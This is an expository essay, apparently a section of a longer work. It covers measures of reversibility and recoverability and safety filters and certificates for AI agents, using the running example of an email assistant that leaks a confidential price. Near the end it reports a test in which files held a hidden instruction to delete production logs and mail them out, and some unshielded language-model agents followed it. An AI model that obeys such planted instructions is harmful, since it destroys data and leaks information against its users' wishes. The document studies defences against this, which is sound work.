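*Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value* (Schubert and Garfinkel, 2017) defines the reversibility of a decision to leave state A for state B as the inverse of the direct cost of returning to A. If returning costs 100, the reversibility is 1/100. If returning is impossible, the cost is infinite and the reversibility is 0. The direct cost covers only the switch itself. For restoring a developed area of Sequoia National Park, it would include demolishing buildings, replanting trees and bringing in animals, but not the tax revenue lost when businesses had to leave.

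Their main example is their own movement, which had no strong ties to any political party. It could have allied itself with one quickly, but becoming apolitical again would have been hard. This affects which later opportunities a movement can take. An apolitical movement can still easily become political if an influential activist group wants a political partner, whereas a political movement can't easily regain its appeal to recruits who dislike its party.

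In a grid world where every move has a certain outcome, the cost of going back could be the number of steps, so cost of return and reachability measure the same thing in different units. The cost definition therefore has the same two faults as the unreachability penalty with a starting-state baseline. It doesn't account for what would have happened without the agent's actions, and once return is impossible, further damage doesn't change the score.

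### How much is worth undoing

Eckerström Liedholm's *Persistence and reversibility* (2019) allows for partial repair. The report, written for Wild Animal Initiative, an organisation that studies how to improve the lives of wild animals, starts from the observation that nobody can fully undo anything. His talk on the report, *Persistence and reversibility of wild animal welfare interventions*, gives the example of flour on a kitchen floor. Sweeping up most of it is easy, but finding the last particle is almost impossible.

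He therefore defines reversibility as the fraction of an intervention's effects that it would be best to reverse if the outcome is bad. This is the r between 0 and 1 that maximises

r × V − C(r) × E,

where V is the benefit of a complete reversal, C(r) is the cost of reversing the fraction r, and E is the good that each unit of cost could do if spent on the next best project. In his example, people dam a river to create wetland and later regret it. Removing the dam drains 95 per cent of the flooded area, but the rest stays in ponds that only new canals would drain. If the canals aren't worth digging, the dam was 95 per cent reversible.

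This definition measures what is worth undoing, which can differ from what anyone can undo. Suppose draining each of the last five percentage points has a benefit of 1 and costs 0.8. If E is 1, digging is worthwhile and the dam is fully reversible. If a better project comes along and E rises to 2, digging each point gives up 1.6 of good elsewhere, which is more than the benefit, so the dam becomes 95 per cent reversible although nothing about the river has changed. The definition also gives a score of 0 both to leaking a harmless remark, because nobody would pay to make a client forget it, and to leaking a ruinous secret, because nobody could make the client forget it.

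The state space also returns in an appendix, where Eckerström Liedholm represents the world as a point in a space with an axis for every variable. He measures reversal by how much it reduces the straight-line distance to the world in which nobody acted. He considers using only some of the variables but finds the complete space less arbitrary. Suppose a thousand trivial variables, such as the temperatures of objects in an office, each differ by 1 because of the confidential email, and the client's knowledge also differs by 1. The distance is √1001, or about 31.64. Making the client forget the price would reduce it to √1000, or about 31.62, which is a reversal of 0.05 per cent by this measure.

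### How long the difference lasts

The same report defines persistence as the expected duration of an action's counterfactual effects, meaning effects that wouldn't have happened without the action. If people plant a forest in a field where one would have grown by itself 25 years later, the planting makes a difference for only 25 years, however long the forest stands.

Persistent effects are usually hard to reverse, but they don't have to be. Eckerström Liedholm hopes that a genetic change in a wild population could pass from one generation to the next by itself and still be reversible with the right tools. An effect can also be irreversible but short-lived. A client who learns tomorrow's price today can't unlearn it, but knowing it makes no difference by tomorrow evening.

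To judge recoverability, it is more useful to consider how much of the difference would remain if we came to regret it and changed course. Suppose campaigners promote an issue, and after two years 60 per cent of a parliament's members consider it important, compared with 30 per cent if there had been no campaign. The campaigners then change their minds and spend a year playing the issue down. The share falls to 45 per cent, while without any campaign it would still be 30. The difference has shrunk from 30 percentage points to 15, so half of it remains.

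This calculation requires a quantity to measure, a date to measure it and an estimate of what would have happened without the campaign, but not a list of the states a parliament can be in. Choosing another quantity can change the result. If the campaign's main effect was to tell members that a dangerous technique exists, a year of playing it down may not make them forget it.

### What waiting is worth

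Reversibility is valuable because people may learn that they made a mistake. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and a separate paper by the economist Claude Henry the same year showed that ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves out this value. The extra value of postponing an irreversible decision to learn more became known as quasi-option value. Traeger's *What's the Option?* (2013) defines it as the value of postponing when the decision-maker will learn more, minus the value of postponing when they won't.

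In Traeger's example, an investor can put 1 into a new technology and can't get it back. The technology is equally likely to succeed, in which case it is worth 2, or to flop, in which case it is worth nothing. Investing now gains 0 on average. The investor can also wait for one period, during which it becomes clear whether the technology works. Suppose gains that come one period later count for 0.9 as much. The investor will invest only if the technology works, so waiting is worth

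0.5 × 0.9 × (2 − 1) = 0.45.

Waiting without learning anything is worth 0, so the quasi-option value is 0.45.

Investing now can be better than waiting, even when the investment is irreversible. If success is worth 4 and later gains count for 0.9 as much as immediate ones, investing now gains 1 on average. Waiting gains 0.9 without learning, and learning adds 0.45, so waiting is better at 1.35. But if later gains count for only 0.6 as much as immediate ones, waiting gains 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9, and the investor should invest now.

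A small change to the first example shows that there is less to gain from waiting when repair is cheaper. Suppose the investor can recover a share k of the money after a flop. Investing now is then worth 0.45k on average. This is 0 if nothing is recoverable, 0.225 if half is, and 0.45 if everything is, the same as waiting.

However, the value of k depends on what the person setting it cares about. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in an OECD manual on cost-benefit analysis, notes that irreversibility comes in degrees. After farmers clear a primary forest, a secondary forest may grow that looks just like it but has different ecological features. Someone who cares only about the view would set k near 1, and an ecologist would set it lower.

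The calculation also assumes that the investor can list what there is to learn, with the value and probability of each possibility. Suppose a third outcome, in which the technology does damage of 10, has a 10 per cent chance, and success and a flop are otherwise equally likely. Investing now then loses 1.1 on average, while waiting still gains about 0.41 if the investor learns of the danger in the meantime. An investor who hasn't thought of the third outcome will still calculate 0 for investing now and 0.45 for waiting, and will think that investing now is much safer than it is.

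According to the OECD, delay gains nothing if waiting can't resolve the ignorance. But people can learn of things they never thought to list, as those who had posted holiday photographs did when face recognition arrived. Schubert and Garfinkel argue that people overestimate the share of plausible futures they have imagined, and so underestimate how many options a hard-to-reverse decision rules out. This is a good reason to be more cautious than the formula implies, but it doesn't establish how much more.

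Waiting can do lasting damage too. In the OECD's example of climate policy, governments may be unable to recover what they spend on cutting emissions, but they may also be unable to reverse the warming that happens while they wait. Similarly, an agent that delays a warning until it is certain may allow harm that can't be undone.

A designer also should not add quasi-option value as a further penalty if the agent already compares acting now with waiting and then choosing. That comparison includes the value of learning, so the penalty would count that value twice.

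### A secret, a reputation and a rule

For the leaked price, the cost of repair depends on what has to be restored. If the client must no longer know the price, the cost is infinite. If the firm only has to be able to sell at its usual price, it could find another buyer, perhaps for $3,000 in time and advertising. Persistence has the advantage of accounting for secrets that expire. If the firm's costs change every quarter, last quarter's minimum is soon of little use to the client. If the firm had planned to publish the figure in six weeks anyway, the difference lasts only six weeks. Quasi-option value is most useful before the email is sent. Asking the user whether the figure is confidential takes a minute and would settle the question, but an assistant has a reason to ask only if it has considered that the figure might be confidential.

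Whether a damaged reputation counts as repaired depends on the baseline. In the earlier example, a client's estimate of the assistant's reliability fell from 0.95 to about 0.90 after one leak, and nineteen more kept confidences brought it back to 0.95. By the cost definition, the repair is complete and took nineteen kept confidences. But if the assistant had never leaked anything, those nineteen would have raised the estimate to about 0.97. Compared with that counterfactual, more than half of the original gap remains.

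The gap also closes more and more slowly, taking 23 kept confidences to halve and another 44 to halve again. Eckerström Liedholm suggests assuming exponential decay when nothing more specific is known. Each halving would then take equally long, and the effect would have a finite average lifetime. In this model of trust, the average lifetime is infinite, although the effect eventually becomes too small to notice.

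The two families can give completely different answers for a new rule. Suppose an agent's mistake leads a government to require companies to report AI incidents, and the government would have adopted the same rule a year later anyway. The mistake made one year's difference, even if the rule lasts for decades. The direct cost of repeal is a parliamentary vote if the legislature wants it, but infinite if the agent has to do it alone. If companies have built their systems around the rule, lock-in adds the cost of changing those systems.

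Ranking these three effects by cost would require a common unit for $3,000, nineteen kept confidences and a parliamentary vote. The problem arises even within one decision. When Schubert and Garfinkel discuss the direct cost of making their movement grow, they include time, money and the members whom growth would alienate, but they don't say how to convert these into a common unit.

### Restoring and compensating

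Suppose the leak costs the firm 10 thousand dollars and an insurer reimburses it. The firm has its money back, but the client still knows the price. Restoration brings back the earlier situation, while compensation provides something of equal value in its place. Refunds and corrections, which software engineers call compensating actions, often compensate without restoring.

International law gives priority to restoration. Article 35 of the UN General Assembly's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) obliges a state to re-establish the situation that existed before its wrongful act, unless this is materially impossible or the burden is "out of all proportion" to the benefit of restoring instead of compensating. The second exception resembles Eckerström Liedholm's rule for when to stop draining the valley, although he compares further repair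 with every other use of the money.

An earlier draft, which a United Nations document quotes, also made an exception for restoration that would breach a peremptory norm, a rule of international law that no state may set aside. Measuring cost in money would miss such limits. For example, the cheapest way to neutralise a leaked price may be to lie to the client about it.

National courts often begin with compensation instead. In the United States and Canada, when someone requests an injunction (an order to stop doing something) before a trial has settled who is right, judges consider whether the harm would be irreparable. In a trade secrets dispute, the Fifth Circuit (2023), a US appeals court, explained that harm is generally irreparable when there is no adequate legal remedy, such as money damages. Under a ruling published by the Federal Court of Canada, harm is irreparable, whatever its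 size, only if it is impossible to quantify in money or impossible to cure.

Irreparable harm is therefore different from irreversible change. A burnt delivery van is gone for good, but its owner can buy another with the damages. A lost sum of money is easy to quantify and return, but the loss may still be irreparable if the person who caused it can't pay. Alexi's *What is the test for damages for irreparable damage* quotes an Ontario court as saying that when harm can't be cured, the usual reason is that one party can't collect damages from the other. Crerar argues in *"The Death of the Irreparable Injury Rule" in Canada* that the term's many meanings have confused the case law.

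Leaked secrets and damaged reputations are standard examples of irreparable harm, but neither qualifies automatically. According to the law firm McGuireWoods, the Fifth Circuit sent one trade-secret case back to a lower court to determine how likely the recipient was to misuse the information before the trial ended, and how hard the damage would be to quantify. Another firm, Finnegan (2014), warns that a company's claim to have lost control of its reputation may fail without evidence such as lost sales or angry customers. In both cases, a change in what people know or believe may do no harm by itself, so what matters is what follows from it.

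Whether an injury can be remedied also depends on when the court acts. In a ruling on confidential information, published by FindLaw, a US appeals court said an early injunction is justified only if a remedy granted after the trial would come too late to repair the injury. Such an injunction works much like waiting in the economists' model, because it keeps a later remedy possible until the judge knows more. It can also impose burdens that prove unnecessary.

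### One comparison in place of a list

Definitions based on cost or duration avoid the worst fault of relative reachability because they don't count states. Adding ten apologies or ten folders to the description changes neither the cost of making the client ignorant again nor how long the client's advantage lasts. Only the version of Eckerström Liedholm's definition that measures distance in a complete state space still depends on such details.

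But if "back" means only that the inbox is empty, recalling the email repairs everything with little effort. If it means that the firm is as rich as before, the insurer's payment is a complete repair too. Compensation counts as restoration when the description of the earlier state leaves out whatever the payment didn't bring back. Eckerström Liedholm accepts a similar substitution when he suggests that the ability to restore the same moral value probably goes along with the ability to change the physical state, though he calls this mainly conjecture.

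So these definitions need a state description only to compare the situation after the repair with a standard for having recovered. A designer has to describe the boundary of what counts as recovered, but can leave the rest of the world undescribed unless it affects the cost of repair or the counterfactual. The boundary still has to follow what people care about, as it did with Armstrong's bucket of water.

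A designer could let the people affected make the comparison, and count an act as undone if they would accept that things had been put right. Courts do something similar after the fact, when an injured party complains of a harm that nobody had listed. But an agent has to predict the complaint before it acts, and even afterwards people can object only to differences they know about.

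## Can a learned representation take the place of the missing state?

Counting goals and measuring the effort of repairs both require someone to decide which facts about the world matter. A neural network might learn this from data. A large language model, for example, compresses the conversation so far into a latent representation, which it uses to predict the next word. If such a representation keeps all the information relevant to what happens next, a designer could compute the recoverable set over representations without listing the states of the world.

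Roboticists already build safety filters on representations learned from camera images. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to language-model agents that drive, shop and give advice. They argue that blocking any output that looks unsafe is not enough, because refusing to act can itself be dangerous, for example when a model stops steering in front of an obstacle and hits it.

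### From a history to a verdict

The method starts with an encoder, which turns the agent's recent observations and actions into a code z. For a shopping agent, an observation is the text of a web page. This history can be as long as the model's context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once.

A decoder maps the code back to a state of the world, such as the balance in the user's bank account. Pandya and colleagues explain in a footnote that if a code fits several states, the decoder should return all of them, and the code is safe only if none is a failure. This is the cautious way of merging states described earlier. But to keep the explanation simple, they let the decoder return a single estimate.

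The failure margin is again the distance from the failure set F. With a $50 budget, for example, it is $50 minus the shopping cart total. As with the drone, a code z is recoverable if its safety value V(z) is 0 or above, but the policy now receives only the code. To check a proposed action a, the filter uses Q(z, a), the value of taking a and then acting as safely as possible. If Q is above 0, the filter allows the action. Otherwise, it substitutes the action with the highest Q.

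Suppose a cart holds eight items costing $30, $25, $20, $15, $12, $10, $8 and $6, and the agent can remove at most five before checkout. Removing the five most expensive items leaves $24, well within the budget. If the agent removes the three cheapest first, it can still meet the budget by removing the two most expensive, which leaves $47. But if it removes the four cheapest first, its last removal can only bring the total down to $60, which is over budget. Removing the fourth item therefore makes the cart unrecoverable, even though it lowers the total.

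Pandya and colleagues trained a small language model, with about a billion parameters, to estimate Q by trial and error in a simulator. The simulator supplied the true margin after each action, so training didn't need a decoder.

### Driving, shopping and giving advice

In the driving test, the agent read a text description of a simulated car's position, heading, and distance from two obstacles and the edges of the road. At each step it chose to turn left, turn right or go straight. With the trained guardrail steering, the car reached its goal safely in 77.3 per cent of runs, compared with 85.2 per cent for a guardrail that received the true state and 39.5 per cent for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and no training for the task.

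The guardrail was worse at judging when it could recover. Its true-negative rate was 0.56, so it flagged only 56 per cent of the actions after which its own recovery policy failed. Pandya and colleagues conclude that it overestimates the policy's ability to recover. This is dangerous because a filter would let through actions from which the policy cannot recover. The guardrail wrongly rejected only about 1 per cent of the actions from which recovery was possible. Since the text described the car's situation almost completely, the errors probably come from imperfect learning rather than missing information.

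In the shopping test, the agent had to get a cart under $50 with at most five removals. The guardrail succeeded with seven of the eight starting carts (87.5 per cent). GPT-4o did equally well without special training, and the small model the guardrail was based on succeeded with five. The guardrail's two-cart lead over that small model is weak evidence that the training helped.

The third test is closer to social effects, because the agent could influence the car only by advising a driver, played by another language model. The guardrail gave advice only when the driver's intended move seemed unsafe. Safe arrivals rose from 44.9 to 64.2 per cent. When the driver listened only to advice that sounded urgent, they rose from 26.4 to 41.6 per cent. But the prompt already gave the guardrail the correct move, so the test mainly measured how persuasively the guardrail could phrase it. Failure also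 still depended only on where the car was.

In all three tests, the learned code replaced the list of states, but Pandya and colleagues still chose the failure set F themselves and had a simulator that could detect when the agent entered it. They acknowledge that many tasks have no reliable simulator and that each guardrail works for only one definition of failure.

### A budget for reputation

To protect a firm's reputation in the same way, a designer would need a quantity, a threshold and a simulator. Suppose the firm counts it as a failure if fewer than 80 per cent of its clients would renew their contracts. The margin is the renewal rate minus 80, so an incident that lowers the rate to 74 per cent gives a margin of −6. The simulator would have to predict how clients react to each leak, apology or silence. Even real renewals are a poor guide to reputation, since they may come months later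 and some clients stay with a firm they no longer trust because switching is expensive.

Alternatively, the designer could describe the failure in words and ask an AI model whether it has happened. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) tested this with eleven models that take both images and text. The models judged whether a robot arm had disturbed an object it was supposed to avoid, in 250 scenes where it had and 250 where it hadn't. The most accurate model overall recognised 95.2 per cent of the harmless scenes but only 56.4 per cent of the failures, and four others recognised fewer than 2 per cent of the failures. If 20 of every 1,000 situations were failures, the most accurate model would catch about 11 of them and raise about 47 false alarms.

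Tabbara and colleagues decided that such judgements weren't yet reliable enough, and defined failure by distances in a simulator. They also trained filters that accept a constraint as a sentence, such as an instruction to avoid a milk box. In one task, when a controller drove the arm towards the forbidden object, the arm hit it in 26 per cent of runs if the object was familiar from training and 52 per cent if it was new. Naming a new harm in words therefore gives only partial protection. A client's trust is probably harder to judge than a toppled bottle, which is visible. However, a language model may be better at judging a draft email than at judging a photograph of a robot arm.

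### Two situations with one code

Suppose the assistant has just sent the confidential price. As before, a recall works only if the client hasn't opened the message, but the mail system doesn't report whether they have. The assistant's history is the same in either case, so the code is the same too. A filter that uses only the code must therefore classify the leak the same way in both cases, and it will be wrong in one of them.

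Mootz and colleagues prove this for any filter whose decision depends only on the code and the proposed action, however well trained the filter is. They also point out that a new encoder can recover information the old one dropped, but not information the observations never contained.

*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) describes two ways a robot's observations can fall short. In an estimation gap, they don't show whether the robot is already violating a constraint, just as an ordinary colour image doesn't show how hot something is. In a prediction gap, the robot can observe a failure once it happens but can't foresee it, as when it tips a bottle without knowing whether it is full. Estimation gaps stopped the robots' controllers from steering away from danger, and prediction gaps made them intervene at the wrong time. The assistant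 has an estimation gap because it can't observe what the client knows, and a prediction gap because it can't foresee the client's angry phone call a week later.

An encoder can discard some information, but according to the survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), it needs to keep the distinctions on which safety-relevant consequences depend. An encoder that loses these can still keep enough to rebuild an image or earn a good average reward.

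Another remedy is to keep a probability for each possibility instead of a single guess. *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (2026) does this by combining the known physical state with probabilities for a hidden task, and computes the highest probability of staying safe forever. If the assistant thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the client has read the price, the chance that a recall works is 10 per cent. Resending and recalling the message doesn't raise that chance, so this approach avoids the earlier error in which the client seemed to forget. But the method needs a list of the possible tasks, and it assumes that the agent can observe whether it is currently violating the constraint, which the assistant can't do.

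### Hidden harm that fades or grows

A filter may still be useful if its designer knows how wrong it can be. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, work out when a lossy encoder, one that discards information, allows a valid safety certificate. They measure true safety by a function h, which is negative in unsafe states. Among all the reachable states that share a code, they choose one as a reference. The fiber defect D is the largest drop in h from the reference to any of the others. If the safety estimate based on the code is no higher than h at the reference, then

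true safety ≥ estimate − D.

In one example, the estimate is 0.5 and D is 0.4, so true safety is at least 0.1. A separate margin covers errors in predicting how the code will change.

D stays finite if the discarded part of the state settles down by itself, as may happen with a leaked price that soon goes out of date. The designer can then allow for a limited amount of hidden harm.

The paper also constructs a system for which no certificate exists. Its hidden variable never affects the code, but it grows by itself and causes harm that increases without limit. Two runs can have identical codes forever while one stays safe and the other becomes more and more dangerous. The model predicts the code perfectly in both runs, so nobody can tell them apart by monitoring codes and actions.

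This also limits filters that adapt to their own mistakes. In *When World Models Lie* (2026), the filter compares the model's predicted code with the code inferred from the next observation, and becomes more cautious when they differ. That helps when the model has been too optimistic about something the agent later observes, but not when a client passes the price on to others without the agent observing it.

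A certificate may still exist for that client. The harm is limited because only so many people could use the price, and Mootz and colleagues show that a limit can be enough even if the hidden variable keeps growing. But the margin must cover the worst case. If that is every competitor knowing the price, a filter with such a margin might stop the assistant from emailing clients at all.

A model can make accurate predictions and still miss a danger that its representation leaves out. In one experiment, a simulated cart balanced a pole on a track that extended 2 metres to either side of the centre. An encoder that kept only the pole's angle and rate of turn predicted its own code very well, but the code left out the cart's position. Two runs with identical codes ended with the cart leaving the track on opposite sides, one after 1.8 seconds and the other after 9 seconds.

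The researchers then trained 30 pairs of encoders that compress four numbers into two. One encoder in each pair was also trained to make the cart's position recoverable from the code. This extra goal lowered the median estimate of D from 0.803 to 0.032, on a scale where safety is 1 at the centre of the track and 0 at the edge. The estimated margins left some region where the certificate could guarantee safety for 29 of the 30 encoders with the goal, but for none of the 29 usable encoders without it. The model's prediction error didn't reveal this difference and was, if anything, slightly larger for the encoders with the goal.

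The experiment measured what a designer could certify, not how safely the cart behaved. The cart stayed on the track with 59 of the 60 encoders. The experiment also relied on someone knowing that position mattered and having its true value in the training data. For linear systems, the paper gives a nearly complete test of whether a certificate can exist, under some further conditions. The test requires any hidden quantity that doesn't fade to be irrelevant to safety. Applying it takes the equations of the full system, including the part that the encoder discards.

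### What a poor code costs

A designer can always avoid dangerous mistakes by refusing more actions. Mootz and colleagues measure how many safe actions a filter must refuse because of the code it uses. They group similar codes and actions into cells and define the overlap as the share of safe actions whose cell also contains a harmful one. A filter that gives one verdict per cell must refuse at least that share of safe actions to stop every harmful action in the data.

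Suppose an assistant's records contain 10 leaks, all in emails to clients, along with 45 harmless emails to clients and 45 to colleagues. If the cells distinguish only clients from colleagues, half of the 90 harmless emails share a cell with a leak, so the overlap is 0.5. Now suppose the cells also distinguish emails that quote a restricted file from those that don't. If all 10 leaks quote one but only 5 of the harmless emails to clients do, the overlap falls to 5/90, or about 0.06.

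They tested three designs on a ball moving through a simulated maze towards a goal. Each run had a block in a random place, which appeared in the camera images but not in the measurements of the ball's position and speed. The planner used a world model, a network that predicts how the code will change. When the filter refused an action, the ball braked. They set each filter's threshold to accept about 2 per cent of harmful actions. They also made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, with the same action harmful in one scene and safe in the other.

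| Source of the filter's code | Overlap | Scene pairs told apart | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model trained without safety labels | 0.96–0.97 | 0% | 30.2% | 39% |
| World model trained with safety labels | 0.94–0.96 | 10% | 31.8% | 32% |
| Separate encoder trained only on safety labels | 0.44–0.46 | 86% | 16.1% | 72% |

Without a filter, the planner also reached 72 per cent of the goals, but 37 per cent of its runs ended against a wall and 11 per cent against the block. With the separate encoder, these shares fell to 6 and 1 per cent. The ordinary world model had received images of the block but discarded the information about it, and adding safety labels to its training hardly helped.

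The filter on the ordinary world model met the 2 per cent limit overall, but accepted 15.3 per cent of the actions that were harmful only because of the block. With the separate encoder, the filter accepted 2.9 per cent of them. An email filter could likewise meet the limit while letting every leak through, if leaks made up less than 2 per cent of all harmful actions.

These figures come from one maze and one world model. The separate encoder succeeded because the block was in the images and a simulator had labelled which actions were harmful. It couldn't have learned to track a block that the camera never showed.

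### Enough for the decision

An agent may not need to know exactly which of several situations it is in if the same action is right in all of them. *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control* (Li and Shen, 2026) calls a representation decision-sufficient if the best controller that uses it does as well, on average, as the best controller with full information. Both controllers have the same options and the same loss function.

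Suppose a harmless email and a confidential one are equally common and have the same code. For the harmless email, sending has a loss of 0, asking the user 0.1, and not sending 0.5. For the confidential one, the same choices have losses of 1, 0.1 and 0. With full information, the average loss is 0. With the shared code, the best choice is always to ask, for a loss of 0.1. If the assistant can't ask, the best choice is never to send, for an average loss of 0.25, so being able to ask removes more than half of the loss caused by the shared code.

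Li and Shen split a controller's excess loss into three parts. The information gap is the loss that remains even with the best possible use of the code. The accessibility gap comes from limiting the controller to certain kinds of rule, and the fitting gap comes from imperfect training. In one test on the language model Qwen2.5, the three gaps were 0.060, 0.047 and 0.022 respectively, with losses on a scale from 0 to 1. More training may reduce the fitting gap, but only a different code can remove the information gap.

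They also examined a controller that decides whether the language model SmolLM2 should help with a request, ask for clarification or refuse. The controller received the text of the policy in force and two on/off features from inside the model. A request for an accessible meeting and a referral had the same features and policy as a request for fabricated documents. Helping with the legitimate request and refusing the other gives an average loss of 0.05. If both get the same response, the lowest average loss is 0.3125, which comes from refusing both. Li and Shen chose this pair afterwards as an illustration.

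Across 96 invented situations that two people rated, the information gap was 0.117 with one set of features and 0.108 with another. It was only about 0.035 in an earlier set of 80 situations, which included some policy areas used to select the features. Two on/off features can express four labels, and three would have been enough to choose a best response in all 96 situations, so the gap arose because the features recorded the wrong distinctions.

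Comparing situations two at a time can miss a conflict. Suppose three situations share a code. Helping or asking is right in the first, asking or refusing in the second, and helping or refusing in the third. Each pair shares an acceptable response, but no response is acceptable in all three. Li and Shen prove that the smallest conflicts never involve more situations than there are options. A filter that can only allow or block an action therefore needs checking only in pairs, but one that can also ask the user needs checking in threes. They constructed their example of a three-way conflict, and a candidate from ordinary language was not confirmed when they repeated the test.

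Calculating an information gap requires a record of the full situation. Li and Shen had one because they wrote the situations themselves. A firm auditing its email assistant would lack such a record, because it does not know what each client has learned.

### Effects that leave no trace

The proof that two states with the same code can't receive different verdicts applies to emails as much as to robots. The successes are harder to transfer because the necessary information was available in each case. The block was visible in the images, the training data contained the cart's true position, and the simulated shop could add up the prices. An agent has no comparable source for a client's private knowledge or a loss of trust that nobody mentions.

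But the assistant has better information before it acts than afterwards. The draft contains the price and the client's address, so an encoder could recognise a likely leak even if its effects will never appear in the mailbox. After the email is sent, the history still contains it, so the assistant can know that the client had the chance to read it or pass it on, even without knowing whether that happened. However, *Towards Safe World Models* warns that an agent with limited memory can forget an observation before its consequences matter. An assistant whose context window no longer includes the email might treat an empty inbox as a full recovery.

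A learned representation is therefore more promising for deciding whether to send the email than for judging whether recalling it worked. Large language models may help with the decision to send, because people have written a great deal about secrets and lost clients. Pandya and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o did well at shopping because such tasks are common in public web data. It did much worse at driving, succeeding in 31.7 per cent of runs. Nobody has run a comparable test on confidentiality or trust.

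Training an encoder specifically for such harms would require correctly labeled examples. Without a simulator, a designer could use records of past actions, as *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) does for agents that use software tools. But records contain only the harm that someone noticed. If a firm discovers 20 of every 100 leaks and records the other 80 emails as harmless, a filter trained on those records will learn that sending a client a confidential price is safe four times out of five.

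## How is undoing defined for software agents that have no model of the world?

An email assistant reads a request, calls a tool such as "send", reads the tool's reply and chooses the next call, all without simulating its client first. Few firms have the simulator or the reliable records of harm that a learned safety filter would need, so engineers define undoing more simply. Some choose a few yes-or-no facts and treat their combinations as the whole state space. Others skip states and label each type of action as reversible or not.

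### A handful of facts

Ali Baheri and Peng Wei's *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* uses yes-or-no facts about an agent's transcript to put a guaranteed limit on the risk of irreversible harm. The transcript is the agent's full state. It contains every prompt, tool call and reply so far, and it keeps growing. An engineer replaces it with a few predicates, statements that are true or false of any transcript, such as "the agent is in a protected folder" or "the user has confirmed". Four predicates give at most 16 states. The actions are types of tool call, including HALT, which hands control to a human and ends the task.

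The method makes four assumptions:

- Given the predicates and the next action, the rest of the transcript adds nothing to a prediction of the next state.
- The engineer marks some states as unsafe, and an agent that enters one can never leave.
- HALT is available and safe in every state that isn't already unsafe.
- The environment responds to an action in the same way whichever agent takes it.

A filter, which Baheri and Wei call a shield, lists the calls it permits in each state. Let Vₖ(s) be the highest probability of harm within the next k calls, starting from state s, for any agent that keeps to the list. Then

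Vₖ(s) = the maximum, over permitted calls a, of the sum over next states s′ of P(s′ | s, a) × Vₖ₋₁(s′),

where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that call a leads from s to s′. V is 1 in every unsafe state and 0 after HALT. With no calls left, it is 0 in every other state too. Suppose a permitted call does harm 1 per cent of the time and otherwise changes nothing. The worst possible agent makes that call every time, so V is 0.01 for one call and about 0.096 for ten.

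Because the formula takes a maximum, the limit holds for every agent behind the shield, even one that remembers the whole transcript or is trying to do harm. A firm can therefore replace its language model without recalculating anything.

Nobody knows the true probabilities, so Baheri and Wei estimate them from logs of past runs. For each state and call, the engineer lists the possible outcomes, and the calculation uses the most harmful probabilities consistent with the logs. If the logs contain too few examples of a call, the calculation assumes the worst outcome on the list. The logs therefore don't need to contain any accidents, but the guarantee fails if the engineer leaves a possible outcome off the list.

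They tested this in a simulated file system, where an agent had to get confirmation before changing a production folder. The agent could do harm either by giving itself access to the folder before confirmation and then writing or deleting there, or by deleting something elsewhere and then sending a message. The logs came from 4,000 runs of a scripted agent that never did either. A shield that treated the logged frequencies as the true probabilities certified a risk of zero, although an adversarial agent could do harm every time. The robust shield reduced the adversary's risk to zero by forbidding 4.2 per cent of the combinations of state and call. A simpler rule, which forbade any call with fewer than ten examples in the logs, was just as safe but ruled out 80.2 per cent of the combinations.

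The same shield then controlled seven agents, the scripted one and six versions of the language model Qwen2.5 (three sizes, each at two levels of randomness). Each agent did 150 runs, 39 of which included a file with a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and mail them out. Without the shield, the share of unsafe runs ranged from zero to 84.7 per cent across the agents. With it, none of the 1,050 runs was unsafe, which puts the average risk below 0.29 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. One mid-sized model completed more tasks with the shield (38.7 per cent, up from 3.3) because a blocked call made it go back for the confirmation it had skipped.

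### The price of a missing fact

These results depend on the predicates containing everything that affects what happens next. Baheri and Wei also bound the added risk when the predicates leave something out. In that case, two transcripts can make the same predicates true but give different probabilities for the next state. Let η be the largest sum of absolute differences between those probabilities, over all next states, for any such pair. Over a task of T calls, the missing information adds at most Tη/2 to the certified risk.

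With T = 20 and η = 0.02, the addition is 0.2, which raises a certified risk from 5 to 25 per cent. To keep the addition to one percentage point, η would have to be 0.001 or less, and few people could claim to predict an office that precisely.

Baheri and Wei use the logs to test whether the predicates are sufficient, but write that the test "can refute a predicate set, never certify one". If the predicates are sufficient, the next state should depend on the current state and call, but not on the previous state. They found no dependence on the previous state in any of the 15 combinations for which the file system's logs had enough data. When they removed the predicate for confirmation, 4 of 7 combinations failed, so the test can detect a missing predicate. With all the predicates in place, the largest difference they measured was 0.08, which would add 0.4 to the risk over ten calls if it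 were real. This difference may well be noise, since randomly shuffled data gave differences of up to about 0.20, but logs of this size can't establish that η is small.

A set of predicates can also pass the test but omit the harm. If the only predicate is "the message is in the client's inbox", earlier events never improve the prediction and η is 0, but the certificate doesn't cover the leaked price.

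The method relies on the engineer to specify which effects are irreversible by marking states as unsafe. In the simulated file system, sending a message counts as harmful only after a deletion elsewhere, so an agent that sent out a confidential price without deleting anything would have a certified risk of zero. The engineer could add a predicate for "a client has received a restricted figure", but then a program or person would have to read each draft and decide whether sending it would make the predicate true.

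The last two assumptions also fit files better than people. A file system treats "delete" the same way whoever issues the command, but a client may respond differently to an assistant that has let them down before. Stopping is also unsafe after a leak that nobody has reported.

### Sagas and compensating actions

The practice of labelling actions comes from databases. *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) addresses transactions that run so long that they delay others needing the same data. It proposes splitting such a transaction into a sequence of smaller ones, called a saga. The database guarantees that either all the smaller transactions finish or compensating transactions amend the ones that did.

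Suppose an assistant arranges a client's visit by booking a room, ordering lunch and then buying a train ticket. If the train is full, the assistant cancels the lunch and then the room. But other people can see each finished step before the saga is over, so the caterer may already have bought the food and may charge a fee.

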